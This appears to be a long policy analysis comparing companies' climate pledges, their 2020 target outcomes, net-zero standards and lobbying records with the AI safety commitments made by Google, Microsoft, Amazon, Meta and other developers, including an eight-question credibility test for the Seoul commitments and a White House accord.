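Thousands of companies have made climate pledges since the Paris Agreement. These pledges are a closer parallel to AI safety commitments than national pledges are, because no treaty binds the companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have made both climate pledges and AI safety commitments. Most net-zero deadlines fall between 2030 and 2050, so the best evidence comes from targets due in 2020. About three in five companies met their targets, but almost a third stopped mentioning theirs, and the press barely covered the failures.

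### How a net-zero pledge is built

A company that pledges net zero promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and balance the remainder with removals by a stated year. Most companies count emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard that divides them into three categories. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for example from its vans and backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from making the chips and concrete it buys to customers' use of its products. For a large technology company, scope 3 is usually the biggest category, and the hardest to measure because suppliers hold the data.

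Companies can count scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids that supply them. The market-based method uses their electricity contracts, so a data centre on a coal-heavy grid can count as clean if its owner buys enough certificates from wind or solar farms.

The company also chooses a base year to compare later emissions against, and ideally sets interim targets so outsiders can check progress long before 2050. An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per dollar of revenue or unit of electricity, so total emissions can grow as long as the business grows faster.

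Many companies plan to balance their remaining emissions by buying offsets, which are credits for emissions that someone else has removed or avoided. Net zero strictly requires removals, such as growing new forest, but many credits only fund emission cuts elsewhere. Net Zero Tracker (2025), a research project that monitors these pledges, found that a third of companies planned to rely on nature-based removals and only 4% had set a separate target for removals. Without a separate target, outsiders can't tell how much a company plans to cut rather than offset.

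These choices let a company report progress while its emissions rise. Take an imaginary company whose revenue doubles in six years:

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1, tonnes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Scope 2, tonnes (market-based) | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Scope 3, tonnes | 140,000 | 270,000 |
| Total, tonnes | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Tonnes per $1 million of revenue | 20 | 15 |

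The company's total emissions have risen by half, but it can truthfully announce that it has halved emissions from its own operations and cut emissions per dollar by a quarter. If it buys 30,000 tonnes of offsets, it can also call its operations carbon neutral. If it had pledged in 2019 to halve its total emissions by 2030, it would have needed to cut them by about 6% a year. It would now need to cut them by about 20% a year.

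### What happened to the targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, using the yearly questionnaires that companies send to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. Together these companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

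Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) had not reached their targets when they stopped reporting on them, before the final questionnaire. The count excludes companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so these 320 were still reporting other information to CDP.

In 2017 Finnair announced that it would cut the carbon intensity of its flights by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had by then set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

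Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies dropped their targets because they had adopted stricter ones. But among those with absolute targets, whose results could be calculated, 63% would have missed. If the same share applies to all 320, about 290 companies fell short, including those that reported it. That is 28% of the sample, compared with the 9% that reported missing their targets. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the dropped targets disappeared in 2020.

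The 61% success rate is also less impressive than it looks. Companies reported their own results, the average target was a cut of only 24%, and targets did not have to cover supply chains. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP.

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Journalists covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already disclosed them. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 targets that disappeared.

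On average, missing a target also had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or rating agencies' environmental scores. Announcing a target, however, had improved media tone and environmental scores. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment likewise rewarded big promises when they graded each other early, but most of the companies' audience never assessed whether the targets were met.

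FedEx and Kraft Heinz are exceptions. Their shares did 4–6% worse than expected in the days around the news, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that publicity can hurt. If so, it mainly hurts companies that admit failure, which gives the others a reason to keep quiet. Companies that got more press coverage on emissions were less likely to let a target disappear, perhaps because scrutiny helps, though these companies may differ in other ways.

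### Are newer pledges better?

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) covers 1,957 large listed companies. Of these, 1,246 have a net-zero or similar target, up from 417 in 2020, but the share with a target has stalled at 64%. In the United States the share slipped from 52% to 51% in a year, while in China it rose from 23% to 28%.

The pledges have become more detailed. Of the companies with net-zero targets, 78% have published a plan for reaching them, up from 69% a year earlier. Only 11%, or about 137 companies, meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a sound target, up from 7%. These criteria cover what a company has promised and planned, so it could meet all seven while its emissions grow.

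This year the tracker also examined how the world's 50 largest listed companies had changed their targets. More had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening came after the start of 2024, and banks and oil companies were prominent among those cutting back. Some changes would not show up in a simple count of pledges, because the companies kept their headline net-zero target but weakened an interim milestone, covered fewer emissions or began calling the commitment an aspiration.

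The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor looks at fewer companies in more depth. Its researchers read each company's sustainability reports, CDP answers and press releases to work out which emissions a target covers and how the company plans to meet it. In the latest edition, from 2025, none of 20 large technology, fashion, food and car companies received even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy report* (2025). NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) adds that none of the 55 companies assessed over four editions has earned an overall rating of "high integrity".

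The two organisations that produce the monitor advocate stricter rules. They chose large, prominent companies, so their results don't represent companies in general. They also found some good practice, such as Apple's commitment to 100% renewable electricity across its value chain by 2030. The Net Zero Tracker, which has a much larger sample, similarly finds that most companies have a target but few have a thorough one.

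### When regulators and courts act

Companies that advertise their climate pledges can face legal consequences. In August 2025 Italy's competition authority fined a company that runs the fashion retailer Shein's European websites €1 million for misleading environmental claims. Shein had advertised that it would cut emissions by 25% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The authority found these promises vague and noted that Shein's emissions had risen in 2023 and 2024.

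In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 and a major player in the energy transition while expanding oil and gas production. The court ordered the company to remove the statements or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, and awarded €8,000 to each of three campaign groups.

In August 2025, a Frankfurt court barred Apple from advertising a version of its watch as "CO2-neutral" in Germany, though Apple paid no fine. Apple had offset the watch's remaining emissions partly with eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but leases on 75% of the land were due to expire in 2029. The judges thought buyers would expect the offsetting to be secure until about 2050.

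These penalties are tiny for companies this large, and each company was penalised for its advertising, not its emissions. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by advertising its pledge less, whether or not it emits less. Still, these rulings show that a voluntary promise can have legal force once a company uses it to sell something. An AI company that advertises its models as safe could in principle face similar claims, but a court would find it harder to decide whether a model was safe than whether a lease expired in 2029.

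### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

All four companies set their main climate targets around 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

| Company | Climate target | Latest reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions from 2019 and reach net zero by 2030 | Up 18% in 2025, and 81% above 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 23% above 2020 in its 2024 financial year |
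| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 16% in 2025, and 58% above 2019 |
| Meta | Net zero across its value chain by 2030, now under review | Up 45% in 2025 |

The Microsoft figure comes from its 2025 report and is older than the others, so it misses some recent construction. Net-zero deadlines are still years away, and a company can in principle buy carbon removals for whatever it still emits. But Google has also promised to halve its emissions from their 2019 level, which would now require cutting its current emissions by 72% in five years.

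Google's results resemble those of the imaginary company above. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. Its operational emissions still fell 2% because it bought large amounts of clean energy. Supply-chain emissions grew 25%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*, and this increase outweighed the operational saving.

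When announcing the results, Google's sustainability chief highlighted new clean energy contracts and the 2% cut (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). The web page for Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) features six figures, but not the company's total emissions. One is Google's estimate that it emitted 58 million tonnes less over the year than it would have if it had taken no action. Google also says its footprint would have been five times larger without its efforts. Together, these estimates imply actual emissions of about 15 million tonnes, against a 2030 target of about 4 million.

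Google did publish the increase in the full report and conceded there that "reaching our climate moonshot is getting harder", according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. The clean energy contracts are also an achievement, since the total would have risen faster without them.

Amazon's emissions are growing faster than its sales for the first time since at least 2021, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*. The company recently set a target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If its electricity use grows to more than 2.9 times the 2019 level, Amazon could meet that target and still emit more from electricity than in 2019. Google's electricity use has already grown about 3.5 times. Amazon stopped disclosing its electricity use a few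 years ago (Joshi, 2026, *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*), so outsiders can't easily check how close it is to the 2.9-times level.

Meta is the first of the four to question its deadline openly. On 19 November 2026 it said it was reconsidering the timelines for its 2030 net-zero goal and a carbon intensity target, according to BusinessGreen's *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal* (2026). Its executives wrote that "demand for AI infrastructure has grown faster than almost anyone projected." Heer (2026) objects in *Meta Admits It Is Unlikely to Achieve Its 2030 Net-Zero Goal* that Meta chose to build the data centres, and adds that no one will penalise the company for missing its goal.

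Heer has a point. Meta may well have failed to foresee the boom in 2020, but it was still building in 2025 despite knowing about its pledge. It did at least announce the review four years before the deadline, which is more open than quietly dropping the target.

### The Antalya AI Pledge

Three days before Meta's announcement, the Turkish presidency of COP31 and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, launched a pledge on AI's own environmental footprint. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* undertake to work in four areas:

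1. Powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably, for example with more low-emission energy.
2. Designing, managing and buying AI responsibly, including reuse and recycling of hardware.
3. Supporting the measurement and reporting of AI's environmental impacts.
4. Funding AI for climate action, especially in developing countries.

The pledge's terms are very loose. Its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". The main text sets no numerical target and gives a list of examples for each of its four actions, from which signatories can choose. Signatories can also select further commitments in an annex. One is for governments "to progressively require" low-emission energy for AI, but it sets no deadline.

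The pledge's review process borrows from the Paris Agreement. Signatories are to review their collective progress at every COP until 2030, starting with COP32 in 2027, with support from the AI summits. This gives the summits a small formal role in a pledge cycle, though the pledge concerns energy rather than safety. ITU (2026) promises that yearly tracking will ensure accountability, but a collective review may not reveal which signatories did nothing. In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, likewise argues that the pledge lacks accountability mechanisms. It wants mandatory disclosure of AI companies' energy and water use.

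Even on these terms, the large American technology companies did not endorse the COP31 AI pledge at its launch. It had 90 endorsements by then, including nine from countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large country among them, and Alibaba the only big technology company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the pledge. Amazon declined to comment, but mentioned its new electricity target. A Turkish minister quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) counted 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments. The pledge remains open for signature until COP32.

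None of them has explained why it didn't join the pledge. They may have wanted to avoid making another promise they expected to break, or annoying President Trump, who promotes both AI and fossil fuels. Cost is a less likely reason, since the pledge requires so little.

Alibaba's signature is also weak evidence of its intentions, because a company's willingness to sign seems to depend a good deal on who is asking. Alibaba has signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, while the four American companies signed both and skipped Antalya.

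### What follows for the same companies' safety pledges

The four companies' climate record is most useful as evidence of what they do when a public promise conflicts with the race to build AI. Google, Amazon and Meta all link their rising emissions to AI infrastructure, and there is no sign in their emissions that they held back construction to protect their targets. Keeping a safety pledge could require a similar sacrifice. For example, a company that keeps the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky could lose revenue and fall behind rivals, so it is reasonable to expect commercial pressure to weaken that promise too.

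But the climate failure rates shouldn't be applied to safety pledges. Emissions depend partly on power grids and chip factories that the companies don't control, whereas a company can decide for itself whether to test a model or publish a safety framework. Those steps also cost far less than rebuilding an energy supply. Although all four companies have fallen behind on climate targets, they have done some of the less expensive parts of a safety pledge. Each has published a framework and scored above average in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers.

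Broken AI safety promises would probably be harder to spot than broken climate pledges. Meta's 45% increase in emissions became news because Meta counts its emissions by a common method and publishes the total. Jiang and colleagues could find 320 vanished targets because CDP had asked companies about their targets every year and kept the answers. No one collects AI companies' safety promises this way, so a researcher looking for vanished ones would first have to compile a list from old web pages and superseded frameworks.

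## What makes a voluntary pledge credible?

Most net-zero pledges come due long after the executives who made them have left, so outsiders need a way to judge a pledge before its deadline. Climate experts developed criteria for this after many early pledges proved empty. By those criteria, the Seoul commitments are strongest on what companies must publish, and the White House accord of September 2026 is strongest on who must oversee the work. Neither states a consequence for companies that break it.

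### The UN's ten recommendations

In 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of experts to set standards for the net-zero pledges of companies, banks, cities and regions. He was responding to growing concern about greenwashing, or making an organisation look better for the environment than it is (Higham, 2022). Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired the group. Its 17 members included a board member of the insurer Allianz, a former governor of China's central bank and a campaigner who had worked for Greenpeace. The group published its conclusions that November in *Integrity Matters* (UN High-Level Expert Group, 2022).

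The experts thought pledges were failing because some organisations had underestimated the task or understood "net zero" differently, while others lacked money or know-how. Some may have wanted only the good press and never intended to keep their word. These problems need different remedies. A common definition helps well-intentioned companies, but catching those that pledge in bad faith requires outside checks.

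The ten recommendations fall into four groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Recommendations | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Define the promise | 1 (announcing a pledge), 2 (targets), 3 (carbon credits) | Leaders pledge publicly for the whole organisation. Targets cover all emissions and come at least every five years. Credits don't count towards interim targets. |
| Change the business | 4 (transition plan), 5 (fossil fuels), 7 (people and nature) | Publish a plan that shows how spending and executive pay fit the target. Stop expanding fossil fuel supply. End deforestation in supply chains by 2025. |
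| Stay open and consistent | 6 (lobbying), 8 (transparency) | Lobby for climate action and not against it. Report every year in a common format, with independent verification. |
| Change the wider rules | 9 (investment in developing countries), 10 (regulation) | Take more risk to fund clean energy in poorer countries. Governments make the standards mandatory, starting with large emitters. |

Some of the details close familiar loopholes. A company should set its first targets within a year of pledging, and those targets should fall due within five years. If it lacks data on its suppliers' emissions, it must say how it is getting the data or what estimates it is using. If its trade association opposes climate action, it should press the association to change and be prepared to leave.

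The experts also restricted what companies may call themselves. A company counts as "net zero aligned" only if a third party has verified its target, it is meeting its interim targets across all its emissions, and the removals it uses to reach net zero are permanent. Google's emissions have risen sharply since 2019, so it would struggle to qualify even as aligned.

The advice for organisations that collect pledges is easier to apply to AI. The UN High-Level Expert Group wanted these organisations to assess their members' performance every year, accept complaints from the public, avoid conflicts of interest and have a transparent process for removing members that break their commitments. It wanted them to try to bring such members back into compliance first. No organisation does any of this for the AI summit pledges.

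The recommendations were only advice, and most companies still fall well short of them. When the report came out, Net Zero Tracker compared existing pledges with the recommendations to show the gaps. Few large companies today meet even the tracker's own minimum criteria. The experts had anticipated the problem, writing that verification and enforcement are difficult in a voluntary system and that companies which pledge worry about competing with those that don't.

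### How the Science Based Targets initiative checks a company

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is the best-known checker of corporate climate targets, and one of several that the UN experts suggested companies use. CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded it in 2015. Under the first version of its net-zero standard, from 2021, it works as follows:

1. A company signs a letter promising to set a target, and SBTi lists it as "committed" on a public dashboard.
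2. The company has 24 months to submit a target, and pays SBTi a fee to check it.
3. SBTi's reviewers check the target's coverage and pace. A near-term target must cover at least 95% of emissions from the company's operations and purchased energy (scopes 1 and 2), and cut them each year by at least 4.2% of their starting level. If the value chain (scope 3) produces 40% or more of the total, a further target must cover at least two-thirds of it. Offsets don't count.
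4. SBTi publishes the approved target. The company then reports its progress every year and reviews the target at least every five years.

The imaginary company cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 60,000 tonnes in 2019 to 30,000 in 2025, well below the limit of about 44,900 tonnes at SBTi's minimum pace. But its value chain (scope 3) emissions have nearly doubled. They made up 70% of its total in 2019, so SBTi would not have approved a target that left them out.

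SBTi's rules are looser than the UN group's. A company could meet its scope 3 requirement by getting suppliers to set their own targets, or by cutting emissions per dollar of value added. SBTi also approves only the target, not the results, so a company can fall behind and still have an approved target.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) publicly marks companies that never submit an acceptable target. In August 2023 it changed Amazon's entry to "commitment removed". In March 2024 it did the same to 239 companies that had missed a deadline, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Microsoft and Unilever kept their approved near-term targets and lost only the long-term net-zero commitment.

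A dashboard that marks missed pledges imposes no fine, but it gives journalists and investors a public record of them. The companies that quietly dropped their 2020 targets were not marked in this way. A similar dashboard for the Seoul AI commitments would have shown eight companies as overdue in December 2025.

### Who checks the checker?

In April 2024 the board of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) announced that it would let companies use carbon credits against their scope 3 emissions. This would have reversed one of SBTi's best-known rules and made many targets much cheaper to meet. Staff protested that the board had not consulted them or followed SBTi's procedure for changing standards. They called on the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the board members who had backed the decision to resign. The board then clarified that the standard had not changed. In July Amaral announced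 that he was leaving for personal reasons. That month SBTi also published a review of evidence suggesting that many kinds of credit don't deliver the cuts they promise. Its draft of a new standard, published in March 2025, kept the restriction on credits.

The rule survived because of the staff and a formal procedure rather than the board. An organisation with less outspoken staff, or no written procedure to appeal to, might well have changed it.

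SBTi's funding also raised doubts. The Bezos Earth Fund, the charity of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, gave it $18 million in 2021 and supported a larger role for carbon credits. Critics suspected the fund of influencing the board's announcement, but the fund denied it. The record does not show that the fund simply controlled SBTi, which marked Amazon as having missed its deadline while SBTi had the fund's money. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the fund had stopped supporting SBTi.

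Fees also create a conflict of interest for SBTi, because they come from the companies whose targets it assesses. An AI developer that hires its own auditor has even more leverage than these companies, because it can replace an auditor it finds too strict. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund that appoints the auditors, would weaken each developer's influence over its auditor.

### An eight-part test

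The UN recommendations on coal, forests and carbon credits have no close counterpart in AI safety. Most of the rest can be reduced to eight questions:

1. **Specific content:** could an outsider tell whether the company had kept the promise?
2. **Near-term milestones:** is there a deadline within a year, and are there more at fixed intervals?
3. **Full coverage:** does the pledge include the whole life of the product, including what customers do with it?
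4. **Published plan:** must the company publish how it will keep the promise?
5. **Independent checking:** does an outsider whom the company doesn't control verify the results?
6. **Board responsibility:** do the company's top leaders have to answer for the pledge?
7. **Consistent lobbying:** does the company promise not to lobby against the pledge's aims?
8. **Stated consequence:** does the text say what happens to a company that breaks it?

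The sixth and eighth adapt the UN advice slightly. The experts asked for a public pledge by an organisation's leaders and for executive pay linked to results, but not for a board committee. The closest thing to a penalty that they recommended was removal from the group of signatories.

The table applies the test to the texts of the two AI pledges, including the deadlines that the six companies added to the accord in December. It does not cover whether companies have kept the pledges.

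| Question | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific content | Partly: companies must set thresholds for "severe risks", but choose the level themselves | Partly: four layers of control, but no definition of "robust internal controls" |
| Near-term milestones | Partly: one deadline, February 2025 | Partly: dates in December and January, and none after |
| Full coverage | Passes: includes "foreseeable use and misuse" | Partly: covers training and deployment, through controls inside the company |
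| Published plan | Passes: "publishing a safety framework" | Partly: companies will announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| Independent checking | Fails: companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Partly: an "independent" auditor that the company hires |
| Board responsibility | Partly: "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | Passes: an independent board committee oversees the work |
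| Consistent lobbying | Fails: no such promise | Fails: no such promise |
| Stated consequence | Fails: none | Fails: none |

The words "if at all" mean that the Seoul pledge does not require independent checking. A company could keep that part of the pledge by writing that no outsider assesses its models or its safety framework. The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous sets a consequence for the model, but the text sets none for a company that releases it anyway.

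Giving the Seoul commitments a pass on coverage is a little generous, because they apply only to frontier models. But they make companies consider what other people might do with a model, which is the nearest AI equivalent of scope 3 emissions. The accord relies on companies' own monitoring, which can't track copies that people download and run on their own computers. This matters for signatories such as Meta and Nvidia, which have released downloadable models.

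The accord's use of auditors is an improvement on Seoul, but auditors need standards to audit against. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They would therefore write the standards, choose the auditors and receive the reports. The UN experts wanted verification by an independent third party using publicly available data.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because without them auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't. As Stan reports, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, which leaves little time to write such rules first.

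The accord clearly passes only one test, because of its board committee. Duball, citing the New York Times, writes that OpenAI reportedly ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee could help with this problem because internal and external auditors report to directors under the accord, so a warning can reach them without going through managers who want to release a model. However, the accord doesn't follow the UN experts' recommendation for climate pledges to link executives' pay to results.

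*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports safety advocates' objection that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That describes enforcement fairly but understates the auditors' role.

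The two pledges make up for each other's weaknesses, and all six companies that signed the accord also signed the Seoul commitments. The companies could therefore instruct their auditors to check their compliance with their own safety frameworks, and could publish the findings. This would require no new summit and would fill the largest gap in the Seoul text for most leading American developers.

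### How AI's own gradings compare

Researchers have also developed tests specifically for AI. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said clearly which capabilities would make them pause development.

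All twelve companies pass the "published plan" line, including the one that scored 8%, so that line can miss a lot. Counting published net-zero plans has the same weakness.

A panel of outside experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index on what they do as well as what their documents say, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The 2025 editions covered risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and plans for controlling much more powerful systems. They also covered how companies engaged with proposed safety laws, a topic neither joint pledge mentions. xAI got its failing grade in the latest edition, from summer 2026, despite having signed both pledges.

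The index measures something different from the credibility test. A company could earn a good grade for practices it never promised to continue, then drop them the following year. It could also make a well-designed pledge and then ignore it. An investor or official deciding how far to trust a company needs both kinds of information. The influence of the grades also depends on who awards them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so companies with poor grades can dismiss it as an opponent, much as oil companies dismiss environmental groups. SBTi has more authority with business partly because companies ask it to check their targets.

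### Do strict criteria put companies off?

The main objection to demanding pledges is that few will sign them. Harstad's model supports this objection, since countries that would refuse a strict agreement may join a loose one and do more in total. Some advocates of self-regulation would also rather build on what companies have already accepted. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

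Climate finance provides some evidence for the objection. In June 2022, Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign whose work the UN experts built on, tightened its criteria and asked members to phase down fossil fuels. GFANZ, an alliance of financial firms, required its members to meet those criteria. That September, the Financial Times reported that large American banks, some of the alliance's most important members, were threatening to leave. The banks were worried about being sued. Race to Zero softened its wording, and in October GFANZ dropped the requirement.

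But the looser terms clearly weren't enough to keep the six largest American banks, which all left GFANZ's banking group within about a month around the start of 2025. The political climate had changed by then, so their departure doesn't prove that loosening the terms was pointless.

SBTi's growth also suggests that many companies will accept outside checks. The number with approved targets roughly doubled in 2023, from about 2,100 to about 4,200, even though SBTi checked their numbers and refused to count offsets. But SBTi had paused approvals for oil and gas companies in 2022, so this growth is little evidence of whether the businesses with most to lose would accept such checks. Strict criteria probably deter the companies for which compliance would be most expensive, and their participation often matters most.

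The short list of signatories is weak evidence that the accord deterred other AI companies from signing, because it isn't clear which others the White House invited.

The UN High-Level Expert Group answered the objection by arguing that if poor pledges earn the same praise as good ones, they undermine the companies that are making an effort and make the public cynical about all pledges. A long list of signatories is then worth little. The group's lasting solution was regulation, which a company can't avoid by declining to sign.

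A pledge scheme can also reduce the conflict by separating membership from approval. SBTi lets a company join by signing a letter, but lists it only as "committed" until it approves the company's target. An AI register could likewise admit any developer that signs, and show which have published a safety framework and which have had an independent auditor confirm that they follow it.

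## Do companies lobby against what they pledge?

Many companies lobby against the policies needed to meet their climate pledges. Judging by figures in InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), about two-thirds of large companies with net-zero targets gave too little support to the policies needed to reach them, and about a quarter mostly opposed such policies. AI companies have a shorter and more mixed record. Several have backed binding safety laws, but some of the same companies, or their executives and trade groups, have tried to weaken or block other such laws. This doesn't break the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, because neither text mentions lobbying.

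### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

*Company lobbying and climate change*, a 2022 report from the London School of Economics, defines lobbying as companies' efforts to influence climate-related decisions, directly or through others. Lobbying can strengthen or weaken climate policy, so a useful measure has to show which of the two a company is trying to do.

InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, collects public evidence of what companies want from governments. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* lists company websites, executives' statements, financial filings, press reports and responses to government consultations, some of which its researchers get through freedom of information requests. They score each item on a five-point scale:

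| Score | Position on a specific policy |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strong support, or a push to make the policy stronger |
| +1 | General support |
| 0 | Unclear |
| −1 | No support, or support with major conditions that would weaken the policy |
| −2 | Opposition |

The researchers compare each position with an outside benchmark. They normally use a specific proposal from the government body responsible for the country's climate pledge, if there is one, and otherwise the findings of the IPCC. They exclude government proposals that lobbying has already changed significantly, so a company can't help weaken a law and then earn credit for supporting the result.

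Consultation responses and statements by top managers carry the most weight, and positions on specific policies count for more than general remarks. The result is a score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying. A second score covers its trade associations, giving more weight to powerful associations and to those where the company has a board seat. Both scores contribute to a grade from A+ to F.

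Because the evidence is public, the grade misses private conversations. It also doesn't show whether a company's lobbying changed any law.

### How many pledges conflict with lobbying

In November 2023 InfluenceMap graded almost 300 of the world's largest companies. It judged 58% to be at risk of "net zero greenwash", meaning that they had a net-zero or similar target but a grade of C or lower. Among the 87% of companies with such a target, the share at risk was about two-thirds.

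The 58% figure depends heavily on InfluenceMap's cutoff. Most of those companies had grades between C and D+, which InfluenceMap gives to companies that support some climate policies but not others. Only 21.5% of all the companies, or about a quarter of those with targets, had a D or lower, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Delta Air Lines. The 21.5% figure is the better estimate of how many companies were lobbying against their own pledges.

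The researchers also counted how many of each company's web pages used net-zero language. The correlation between this count and the company's lobbying score was 0.11, so companies that talked more about net zero tended to have only slightly better lobbying scores.

European companies' lobbying has become more consistent with climate goals. ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned* reports InfluenceMap's results for 200 companies based in the EU. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying was consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C rose from 3% to 23%, and the share working against climate goals fell from 34% to 14%. Trade associations lagged behind companies, with only 12% rated positively in 2025.

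Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* used InfluenceMap's data to examine 466 companies and associations that attended the COPs of 2023 and 2024, and found that the vast majority were silent or non-committal about global climate agreements. Silence doesn't contradict a pledge, but it means governments hear mostly from opponents.

### TotalEnergies and its trade associations

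In 2021 the French oil company TotalEnergies promised to support "policies aimed at measuring and reducing methane emissions", including through its trade associations. *French Oil Giant Backs Dozens of Lobby Groups Fighting New Methane Rules* (Marchand and Jordan, 2026) reports that the company belonged to at least 32 associations that had worked to oppose, weaken or delay such policies in the previous two years. The article drew on internal correspondence and public records, and appeared in DeSmog, which investigates opposition to climate policy.

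At least 25 of the groups supported delaying or weakening the EU's Methane Regulation, which would make oil and gas importers meet standards on leaks in their supply chains. TotalEnergies is the largest importer of American natural gas to Europe, so the rules could cost it a lot. In May 2026 one of its executives and members of a trade group discussed ways to delay and amend the rules, according to emails that DeSmog saw. The import rules were due to take effect in January 2027, but in October EU ministers recommended a one-year delay, and the European Parliament wants a three-year delay.

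TotalEnergies says on its website that it supports the regulation and wants more clarity about what importers must do. It told DeSmog it wanted to balance the regulation with energy security, but did not answer questions about its trade associations. On InfluenceMap's scale, the website statement would probably score +1, while an association's call for a long delay would score −1 or −2. The emails would not have affected any score before journalists obtained them.

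None of this proves that TotalEnergies caused the delay. The Trump administration also lobbied against the rules to protect American gas exports, and companies join trade associations for other reasons, such as technical standards and training. But TotalEnergies has left an association over this issue before. In January 2021 it quit the American Petroleum Institute, partly because the institute had supported the rollback of American methane rules.

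The case also shows why trade associations are useful to their members. An association can claim to speak for a whole industry and its jobs, and often knows more about the technical details than the officials it lobbies. Members can support a goal under their own names while their dues pay for a campaign against the rules that would achieve it. A member challenged about the campaign can say it was only one of many.

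### What disclosure and shareholder votes have changed

Investors have pressed companies to reveal these conflicts. PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, treats undisclosed trade association memberships and payments as warning signs. In 2022 a group of investors published the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which asks companies to compare their associations' positions with the Paris goals and act on any conflict.

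More companies now report on their lobbying, but few do it well. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) checked the reports of 450 companies against InfluenceMap's database. Nearly three-quarters disclosed something about their own lobbying, but only 15% did so completely and accurately, and almost 90% said little or nothing useful about their trade associations. More than 100 companies have published detailed reviews, which InfluenceMap found had steadily improved. InfluenceMap, which works closely with investors, credits investor pressure, though EU reporting rules probably helped too.

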